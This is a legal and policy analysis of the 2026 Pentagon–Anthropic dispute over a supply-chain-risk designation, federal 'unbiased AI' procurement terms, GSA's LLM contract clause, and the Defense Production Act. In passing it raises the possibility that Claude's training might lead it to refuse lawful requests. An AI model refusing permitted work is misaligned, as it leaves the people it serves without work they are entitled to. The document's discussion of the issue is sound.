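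This part of the ruling fits poorly with *Hesai*, in which another panel of the same court refused to assume that a response would have made no difference. The Pentagon had a stronger claim to urgency against Anthropic, because Claude was already running in military systems during a war. Yet the removal order gave Pentagon offices 180 days to stop using Claude. Replacing software takes time, but asking Anthropic to respond within a week would hardly have added to the delay.

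### Why the courts disagreed about retaliation

Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's public views on AI safety for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 supports this reading, since he offered to leave Anthropic alone if it accepted the term. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's reading, because it expressly counts Anthropic's public statements against the company. Lin also inferred from a government brief that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing. That inference is weak because the brief described a risk that would remain under any contract, which does not show what Hegseth would have done if the company had agreed.

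The courts also judged different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under section 4713, which removed Claude from Pentagon work. Lin also reviewed the February announcements, and a refused contract term does not explain why Hegseth told a shipbuilder to stop using Claude for its civilian customers. One can therefore accept the D.C. Circuit's account of the narrower action and Lin's account of the broader ones. Her decision on the first designation is harder to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's, because Hegseth made both determinations on the same day.

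### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. At the oral argument in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). Her dissent applied the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific ones before it. For example, a restaurant sign that bars "dogs, cats and other animals" does not bar human customers. Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only manipulation meant to subvert or deceive, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful terms officials dislike.

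Her reading explains why Congress included the word "maliciously". If any deliberate design choice counts as manipulation, the references to sabotage and malice add almost nothing. The majority can reply that Congress had the 2011 statute as a model when it passed FASCSA, but changed "an adversary" to "any person". It also added "extract data", which a company can do without hostile intent.

Henderson's argument is stronger. The change to "any person" matters under her reading too, because it lets the government exclude a saboteur without proving that he is an adversary. The power to exclude a company as a security risk, sometimes before it can respond, makes most sense against people who hide what they are doing. If a supplier states its limits openly, the government can negotiate or decline to buy.

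### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need tools they can rely on for every lawful order. This argument does not depend on Anthropic having acted in bad faith. Michael testified that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but during a missile attack an officer would have to wait to reach a company executive.

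The limits are also open to interpretation. Neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has a sharp boundary, so someone has to decide whether the limits cover a new operation. If the company decides, unelected executives have a say in military policy, but if the Pentagon decides, the limits may not restrain it much. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

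Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned another software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. This is weak evidence of a veto, because the record does not show what the executive was worried about and the company did nothing to stop the operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

In Anthropic's favor, the company announced its limits in advance. The Pentagon had known about them for two years and could plan around them, which nobody can do with sabotage. One limit also came from the company's judgment of what its product could do safely. A helicopter maker that refuses to approve its aircraft for flight in icy weather may lose a sale to the Army, but it has not sabotaged anything. The comparison fits Anthropic's limit on surveillance less well, because that limit rested partly on a view about what the law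 ought to forbid.

"Veto" also overstates the power Anthropic had. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch off an installed model. It could complain about a breach and perhaps sue, or refuse to supply the next version. Claude could be a more direct obstacle if its training led it to refuse a lawful request, but the Pentagon can check for such refusals when it tests a model.

The need for a dependable supplier is a good reason to stop buying Claude and replace it in military systems. Whether it also justifies a formal exclusion depends on other contractors' products. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven platform, so ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed it. The government made this point in court, and Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and that the ordinary debarment rules also restrict subcontracting. But the rule she quoted exempts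 commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might include the public version of Claude.

The Pentagon could have solved the problem more simply by directing its contractors to stop using Claude in the affected systems, without finding that Anthropic might sabotage or manipulate anything. That would have required changes to individual contracts, and some contractors would have asked for money to rebuild their products. A designation is quicker and gives the Pentagon a threat to use in its next negotiation.

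### What contractors may still do with Claude

The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It operates through FAR 52.204-30, the same clause the government uses against DeepSeek. The National Law Review quotes the clause as forbidding contractors to provide or use banned products "as part of the performance of the contract". A shipbuilder may not use Claude to write sonar software for the Navy, but it can use it to design a civilian ferry. Part B of section 889, by contrast, would make the company ineligible if it used Huawei switches for either job.

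| | Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | Every company that does business with the military | Suppliers to national security systems | Contractors whose contracts carry the ban |
| What it forbids | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Using Anthropic as a supplier for those systems | Supplying or using its products in performing the contract |
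| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by Lin | Blocked by Lin | In force |

Lin's injunction also covers President Trump's order to civilian agencies. Those agencies no longer have to avoid Claude because of his post, though they may still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

Even a ban limited to contract work has an unclear scope. The National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a contract. Another difficult case is an office program with Claude built in, which the same employees use for military and civilian work. Separating the two uses may cost more than switching models, so some contractors may choose to drop Anthropic entirely. The ban would then also affect part of their private business.

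The D.C. Circuit's judgment does not by itself require contractors to act. According to Mondaq, the duty to remove Anthropic's products or certify that they are gone arises only when a contracting officer directs it in writing. The National Law Review nevertheless advises defense contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Claude.

The Pentagon has also sent contractors certification requests, which vary in their wording. A company that signs a form promising not to use Claude at all commits to more than the clause requires, and risks a False Claims Act case if it knows the promise is false. A careful contractor would therefore limit its answer to work under the contract. Mondaq gives September 30, 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for ending its Anthropic-related activities, about a month after the 180-day period in the original order would have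 ended.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, and that Hegseth bypassed the notice Congress required. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process and ignores direct evidence of retaliation. Anthropic warns in the petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

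A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support of Anthropic (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On November 18 the government asked the full court to deny a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That argument is difficult to accept after a ruling that makes a supplier's motive irrelevant.

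In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), Samuel Morse predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant very few requests for such review. The court had not announced a decision as of November 20, the date of the article.

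The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The surviving designation has stayed in force throughout the litigation, and if the full D.C. Circuit agrees to hear Anthropic's case, that alone will not lift it.

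## Contract clauses written for language models in 2026

The dispute with Anthropic was about what the Pentagon may do with a model. Two other sets of contract terms, both new in October 2026, concern how a model behaves and how its supplier looks after it. The first is Pentagon contract language that implements a White House order against "woke AI". The second is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA).

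### The two "unbiased AI" principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), meaning models that generate text in answer to prompts, whose developers followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
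- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. But the order's definition covers only models that produce language, and agencies must extend the rules to image generators only where practicable.

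Under the order, a developer can satisfy the second principle, neutrality, partly by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's question), specifications or test results. The rule is therefore closer to a transparency duty than its name suggests. A developer could apparently instruct its model to favor one side of a political argument, as long as users could easily see the instruction.

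The first principle has no such alternative, and no LLM fully meets it, because all of them sometimes produce false statements in confident language. The order addresses this only by calling for guidance that accounts for "technical limitations".

The order is on firmer legal ground than the vaccine mandate that courts blocked in 2021 because it concerns the product an agency buys. Even the Eleventh Circuit's narrow reading of the Procurement Act lets agencies specify what a product must do. The order also states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

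### The documents a vendor may have to supply

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as memo M-26-04, gave agencies their instructions on December 11, 2025. An agency buying an LLM must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
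- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Frontier developers publish most of this already. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes a reseller has made to the model. It may also ask about changes made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, that includes American states as well as the European Union, so a developer might have to tell an agency how it adapted its model to a state AI law. The memo discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

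Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair. Agencies may request a vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them, but the memo does not require anyone to repeat the tests. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before exercising an option to extend a contract.

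The memo does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Much of frontier developers' work on the Pentagon's classified networks therefore probably falls outside the mandatory rules. The Pentagon has its own policy for those systems. Its January 2026 strategy defines responsible AI partly as AI without "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with its answers, according to LexBlog. Hegseth said in a speech that month, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

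### Fifteen business days to answer

OMB told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the rules to its contracting staff in May. The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, with standard wording for solicitations and contracts and an attachment to help officials choose which documents to request.

Under the guidance, the Pentagon can send a contractor written notice of an output that appears to violate the principles, and the contractor then has 15 business days to respond. MeriTalk reports that John Tenaglia, the official who issued the guidance, calls compliance "mandatory", but that Pentagon offices may tailor the model contract language to the complexity and risk of each purchase. The guidance also requires subcontractors that help provide the AI to comply.

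Under OMB's memo, a bad answer from the model is grounds for termination for default only if the vendor refuses to take corrective action. If an agency terminates the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem, the executive order requires the vendor to pay the decommissioning costs, presumably those of removing the model and moving users to another.

Proving a violation will be the hard part. Suppose a Navy historian asks a model from Alder, the imaginary developer, about a battle in 1942 and gets an answer that leaves out one side's losses. Alder could reply that the model made an ordinary mistake and gives the full figures when asked again. The Pentagon would need a pattern of similar answers to show that the model is defective. Proving a breach of the neutrality principle would also require evidence that Alder intended the slant.

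Agencies are supposed to label the requirements as material to payment, which would help the government in a False Claims Act case. The label is not decisive, because under *Escobar* courts also consider whether the government would actually have withheld payment. The documents create a clearer risk of liability than the model's answers do, since whether Alder concealed a system prompt or altered its test results is a question of fact, while people can argue indefinitely about whether an answer was neutral.

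Lyskawa (2026) reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly, and that it might deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. A frontier developer can reuse its published documents for every sale, while a start-up that builds on someone else's model has to ask that model's developer for information no one else holds.

### When GSA's clause applies

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026. It matters to the Pentagon because military offices can buy through GSA's agreements. GSA added products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its main schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says GSA will add the clause to schedule contracts through mass modifications, which change many contracts at once. These modifications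 do not add the clause to the Pentagon's direct agreements with developers.

The clause applies only if LLM functions are a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. If a contractor uses Alder's model to draft its own invoices, the clause does not apply, even if some government data passes through the model. It also does not apply when the LLM is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

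The clause's coverage of office software is less clear. The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final version expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A word processor sold mainly for its AI drafting assistant would presumably be covered, while one with a rarely used summary button might still be exempt.

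### Data limits, warnings and government tests

Contractors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorizes it. They also may not sell the data or use it for advertising, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). They must keep the data logically separate from other customers' data, and generally on agreed premises or government-approved cloud services. When the contract ends, they must delete the data and any model weights they fine-tuned for the government. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that leaving deletion until then may be costly or technically impracticable.

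The protection also covers what outsiders could learn from the government's pattern of use. For example, a supplier that sees a burst of questions about one country might infer that an agency is preparing to act there.

The clause sets several deadlines for telling the government about changes and problems:

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 days beforehand |
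| The model's provider decides to retire it | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| A material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days |
| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge |
| A security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day notice is the closest either set of terms comes to a safety rule for the model itself. Alder may still weaken its model's safeguards, but it must tell the agency, which can then stop using the model. The duty covers only the model the agency bought, and Alder does not have to inform its other customers or the public.

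The clause also regulates the model's design by requiring "commercially reasonable" means for people to oversee the model, intervene and trace what it did. A system that works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents or acting as an agent, must provide a summary of the steps it records, but it does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the LLM to prioritize objectivity. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use at any time. These powers may matter more than the contractor's promise, because an agency can act on its own test results without proving in court that the contractor's efforts were unreasonable.

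Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An official could use such a vague phrase to justify suspending a model over answers he dislikes politically, and the contractor would lose business without having broken any clear rule.

### How industry changed the clause

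GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth announced the exclusion of Anthropic. The draft covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but did not define the term. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, it would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred suppliers from refusing to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026).

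The license and the ban on refusals both resemble the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon was demanding from developers. GSA retreated from both terms in its June draft. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the change to the license, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA removed the ban on refusals. A second round of comments led to further changes, which Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares with the June text.

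| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "AI capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign technology | Ban on foreign AI components | Preference for American LLMs | Preference for American LLMs, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Bias | Contractor follows the unbiased AI principles | Detailed duties covering training data, prompts and configuration | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
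| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for its AI providers | Separate clauses for four roles, including developers | Terms flow down to AI subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | For noncompliance | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

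Most of these changes favor suppliers, although the power to suspend became broader. The bias duty changed the most. Tillipman welcomed the removal of most "unbiased AI" language and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not abandon the principles entirely because the executive order still binds it, so contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request.

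The Pentagon's guidance makes compliance with the two principles a material requirement, while GSA asks for reasonable efforts toward something similar. The same chatbot could therefore be held to a stricter standard when a military office buys it directly than when the office orders it through GSA, unless the office adds its own terms to the order.

Industry had more success with GSA than with the Pentagon, which got "any lawful use" terms from nearly every frontier developer it approached. The Pentagon negotiated with a few companies one at a time, and each knew that a rival might accept. GSA was drafting one clause for thousands of sellers and had to ask for public comment. Many of those sellers could not have granted the license GSA wanted, because they resell other companies' models.

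### Sellers that do not control the model

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool depends on an AI provider whose click-through terms the company cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that this provider complied with every part of the clause.

The June draft tried to solve this by binding the provider too. Its duties would have reached developers that were not party to the government's contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Developers objected. An Nvidia executive wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the final clause largely adopts that principle.

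Whether the terms apply to Alder depends on where the data go. If the company sends the department's documents to Alder's servers, Alder handles government data and the company must pass the relevant terms on to it. If Alder refuses them, the company must find another provider or risk breaching its contract. If the company runs a copy of Alder's model on its own servers, Alder receives no government data and the terms do not apply to it.

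In the second case, only the company promises reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, which it did not train. In practice, it can only choose a suitable model, write sensible instructions and test the answers. The duty to train the model for accuracy therefore does not bind the developer that trained it. Section 1513, on the security of AI systems, leaves a similar gap when a developer sells through intermediaries.

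The company also needs its provider's help to meet the notice deadlines, because it cannot report an incident on Alder's servers until Alder tells it. The clause partly allows for this by starting several deadlines only when the contractor learns of the event. A contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can rely on their attestations and existing security certifications, but remains responsible to the government if these prove wrong.

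PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the June draft's flow-down duties unworkable for developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. The final clause does not require contractors to pass foreign-control terms down to developers of "fully open" models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception does not cover models with only public weights, but a developer that merely published the weights handles no government data and would usually fall outside the flow-down anyway.

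### One model for everyone, or a government version

Developers can usually comply with these terms without the expense of changing their main model, which limits how much the terms could influence AI development beyond government. Alder can publish its system prompt, write different instructions for government users and run the model on separate servers, all without retraining it. OMB's memo lists customizable instructions, added on top of a model's own system prompt, among the controls an agency may ask about.

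A duty that applies to training could have a wider effect, because training a second frontier model only for the government would be very expensive. But requiring "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy probably adds little to what commercial customers already expect. Alder would have to change its main model only if the government wanted something that instructions or light retraining could not achieve.

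GSA's intellectual property rules slightly favor building a single model for all customers. If Alder builds a version exclusively for the government, the clause limits its right to distribute that version to others and generally requires it to delete the custom weights when the contract ends. Alder keeps general improvements to its own model that do not derive from government data, so it has a reason to put its best work into the model it sells to everyone.

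There is better evidence that developers made government versions than that they changed their public models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for American national security agencies that it said refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic built them to meet those agencies' needs and announced them before the executive order. The products that GSA added to its schedule in August 2025, by contrast, were the companies' familiar brands. Within weeks of the order, GSA officials presented them as consistent with the new policy on ideological bias.

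OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their public models in the autumn of 2025. The order may have encouraged this, but a company that sells a chatbot to people of all political views has its own reasons to run such tests. The tests are not evidence that either company retrained its main model to win federal business.

The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release also makes a separately trained version less practical. In a month, a developer can adjust the instructions and filters, and perhaps do some light retraining, but can't build another frontier model. The government will most likely get the same underlying model as other customers, with adjustments for government use.

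### How long the terms will last

OMB's memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. The executive order has no expiry date, but a president can revoke it, as President Trump revoked the 1965 order on discrimination. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, which stays in force until GSA rescinds or replaces it through formal rulemaking. GSA says the rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment.

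Congress could make AI terms more durable by writing them into the fiscal year 2027 NDAA (H.R. 8800 in the House, S. 4784 in the Senate). The Senate version also contains the proposed limit on share buybacks. Neither bill had become law by November 2026.

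## The Defense Production Act as a way to compel supply

A company can normally avoid a procurement condition by declining the contract. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which Congress passed to supply the Korean War, limits that choice by letting the president require a company to accept certain orders and fill them before its other work. The Biden administration used the DPA to make AI developers report on large training runs. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

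### The powers Congress kept

The original Act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three in 1953 and let the others expire, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property. Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the government compel supply. Title III lets it pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

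Section 101, in Title I, gives the president two powers. The priority power lets him require a company to put a contract ahead of its other work if he "deems" this necessary or appropriate for the national defense. He can also require a company to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. The allocation power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities among users.

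Section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act requires a finding of scarcity only when the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Pentagon would therefore not have to show that Claude is scarce to put its own order first. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition for any use of Title I.

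*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of "national defense" to subsidize favored industries. That criticism hardly applies to a military order for an AI model, which is national defense in the ordinary sense.

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena and inspect a company's records and premises. The president can use these powers only to get information needed to administer or enforce the Act, which includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

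Willfully violating Title I or section 705 is a crime, and the Act's maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. For a developer with billions in revenue, the injunction and the risk of prison for its executives matter far more than the fine.

Section 707 protects companies from liability for complying with orders under the Act, even if a court later finds an order invalid. If Alder, the imaginary AI developer, delays a bank's work to fill a Navy order, the bank cannot recover damages for the delay. But the government does not promise to cover a company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies for the cost of settling with veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide the companies had made under DPA orders.

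### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary, and most of its powers lapsed when Congress missed the September 30, 2025 deadline to renew them. A law passed in November extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the agency's 2026 update of that report. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law extended them again, to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

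During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had priority. The liability protection in section 707 does not expire.

On December 3, eight days before the deadline, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing for another stopgap, through March 31. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress added a provision to do so, as it did in September.

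Congress is also considering a longer renewal. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would let the president use Title I only during a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit may be weaker than it appears, because presidents often declare national emergencies and keep many in force for years. The House Rules Committee (2026) received similar text in June as a proposed amendment to the fiscal year 2027 NDAA, which Congress had not finished by early December.

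### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department runs the priorities system under a regulation, 15 CFR part 700, and lets the Pentagon place "rated orders" through it. Most are routine orders for military equipment. An order for Alder's model would go through these steps:

1. **Rating.** The Pentagon labels the order DO or, for programs of the highest urgency, DX. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over unrated work.
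2. **Order.** The document must contain the rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the regulation applies. An official's public demand for cooperation is not a rated order.
3. **Reply.** Alder normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
4. **Performance.** Alder reschedules other customers' work if it has to. It may charge its normal price, but it may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order.
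5. **Suppliers.** Alder passes the rating on to suppliers whose goods or services it needs. If it rents servers for the work, the cloud company must give that order priority too.

Section 700.13 of the regulation sets out when a company may or must refuse:

| The company | When |
|---|---|
| Must accept | In general, even if the order will delay unrated customers |
| Must refuse the requested date, and offer the earliest date it can meet | It cannot deliver in time, or delivery would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher priority that it has already accepted |
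| May refuse | The buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" |
| May refuse | It does not supply the item or cannot perform the service |
| May refuse | It makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years |

As the last row shows, the regulation lets Alder refuse a rated order for a powerful research model that it keeps for its own staff and has never sold access to.

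A company can use these grounds for optional refusal only if it treats its customers alike, and the regulation lets the Commerce Department override the refusal. The grounds therefore protect a company well against an ordinary contracting officer but poorly against an administration whose cabinet has decided to get the product. In that case, the company would have to argue that the order exceeds the statute.

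### The reporting rule for training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Act to obtain information about AI development instead of the models themselves. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity.

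Developers had to describe their training activities, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to compel these reports.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies. It argued that the government needed to know whether the models available to the defense industry were safe and reliable. This argument fits reasonably well with section 705's purpose of studying industrial capacity. It is weaker, however, because the rule would have covered every sufficiently large model, including ones that no defense supplier planned to use.

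President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished its rule. The reporting requirement reached further into a developer's business than any of the Pentagon's 2025 and 2026 contract terms, because it applied to models the government did not buy and to companies that had never sold to it. But it required very little of developers, who had to report their test results but did not have to act on them or delay a release.

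### The threat against Anthropic

Hegseth raised the Act at his meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, but never said publicly what he would order. The Associated Press described the aim as broader authority to use Anthropic's products without the company's approval. The Pentagon might have achieved this by removing contract terms. Lawyers at Jones Walker instead described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic "redesign the safety architecture of its product".

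Critics objected to the threat on political and legal grounds. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that misusing the Act would destroy bipartisan support for it. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called the threat executive overreach and a signal to other AI companies of what the government would do to them.

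By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act, Lawfare reported, and Hegseth announced that he would instead designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the Pentagon could not do without Claude and the second that Claude was too risky to keep. Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so no court has decided what such an order could have required.

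### Access, contract terms and retraining

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the government can use the Act to compel Anthropic depends on what it demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, reproduced part of his analysis in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) and asked readers for credible opposing views.

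**Priority access to the existing service** is the easiest demand to justify. Suppose Alder is short of computing capacity and the Navy is waiting behind commercial customers. A rated order can move the Navy to the front of the queue, which is what Title I is for. Priority access would not have resolved the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude.

Using the Act to remove contract terms is much more contestable. Anthropic could have cited the regulation's protection for "regularly established terms of sale", since its two limits had applied throughout its work for the Pentagon, before any rated order. The government could reply that the phrase concerns commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery, and that Anthropic's usage policy was not regular because the company had already negotiated special terms for the Pentagon.

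Anthropic has the better reading of the regulation, since a limit on use is a normal part of a software license. But the Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway, and the question would then be whether the statute allows that. Section 101 lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of a contract but doesn't specify who sets its terms. If a supplier could attach any condition, it could easily defeat the priority power. But the section mainly concerns which customer comes first, and the power to dictate every term would be much larger. A court could plausibly rule either way.

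Retraining would require Anthropic to do new work. The government's best textual argument is that section 101 covers anyone the president finds "capable" of performing a contract, and Anthropic is plainly capable of training a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov, a less restrictive version for national security agencies, so the government could say it was ordering another custom version, a service Anthropic already provided.

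The government has previously ordered products that companies did not normally sell. The military prescribed the formula for Agent Orange, which mixed two herbicides that chemical companies already made. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors, a car maker, produce ventilators. Neither example settles whether the Act can compel a company to make such a product. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a medical company when Trump invoked the Act, and the Supreme Court's Agent Orange decision concerned who should pay for the settlements, not whether the military could order the product.

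The arguments against compelled retraining are stronger. The regulation lets a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Congress also created Title III to pay for new productive capacity, which suggests Title I mainly covers what companies can already provide. Claude Gov is a weaker precedent than it looks, because agreeing to make one custom model does not mean offering every version for sale.

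An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce. A court can tell whether a supplier has delivered 500 ventilators, but not whether reluctant engineers did their best to remove a model's restrictions. Section 101 excludes employment contracts, so the government could not stop those engineers from resigning. The Pentagon would also be relying on a model from people it had forced to make it, which would be strange given that officials feared Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

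The government might try to avoid these problems by ordering the model's weights and doing the retraining itself. That would require Anthropic to hand over its most valuable asset, which it does not ordinarily sell.

### Speech and presidential power

A developer could also argue that compelled retraining violates the First Amendment. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The company said that code is speech and that the government could not force it to write code it opposed. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never resolved the dispute.

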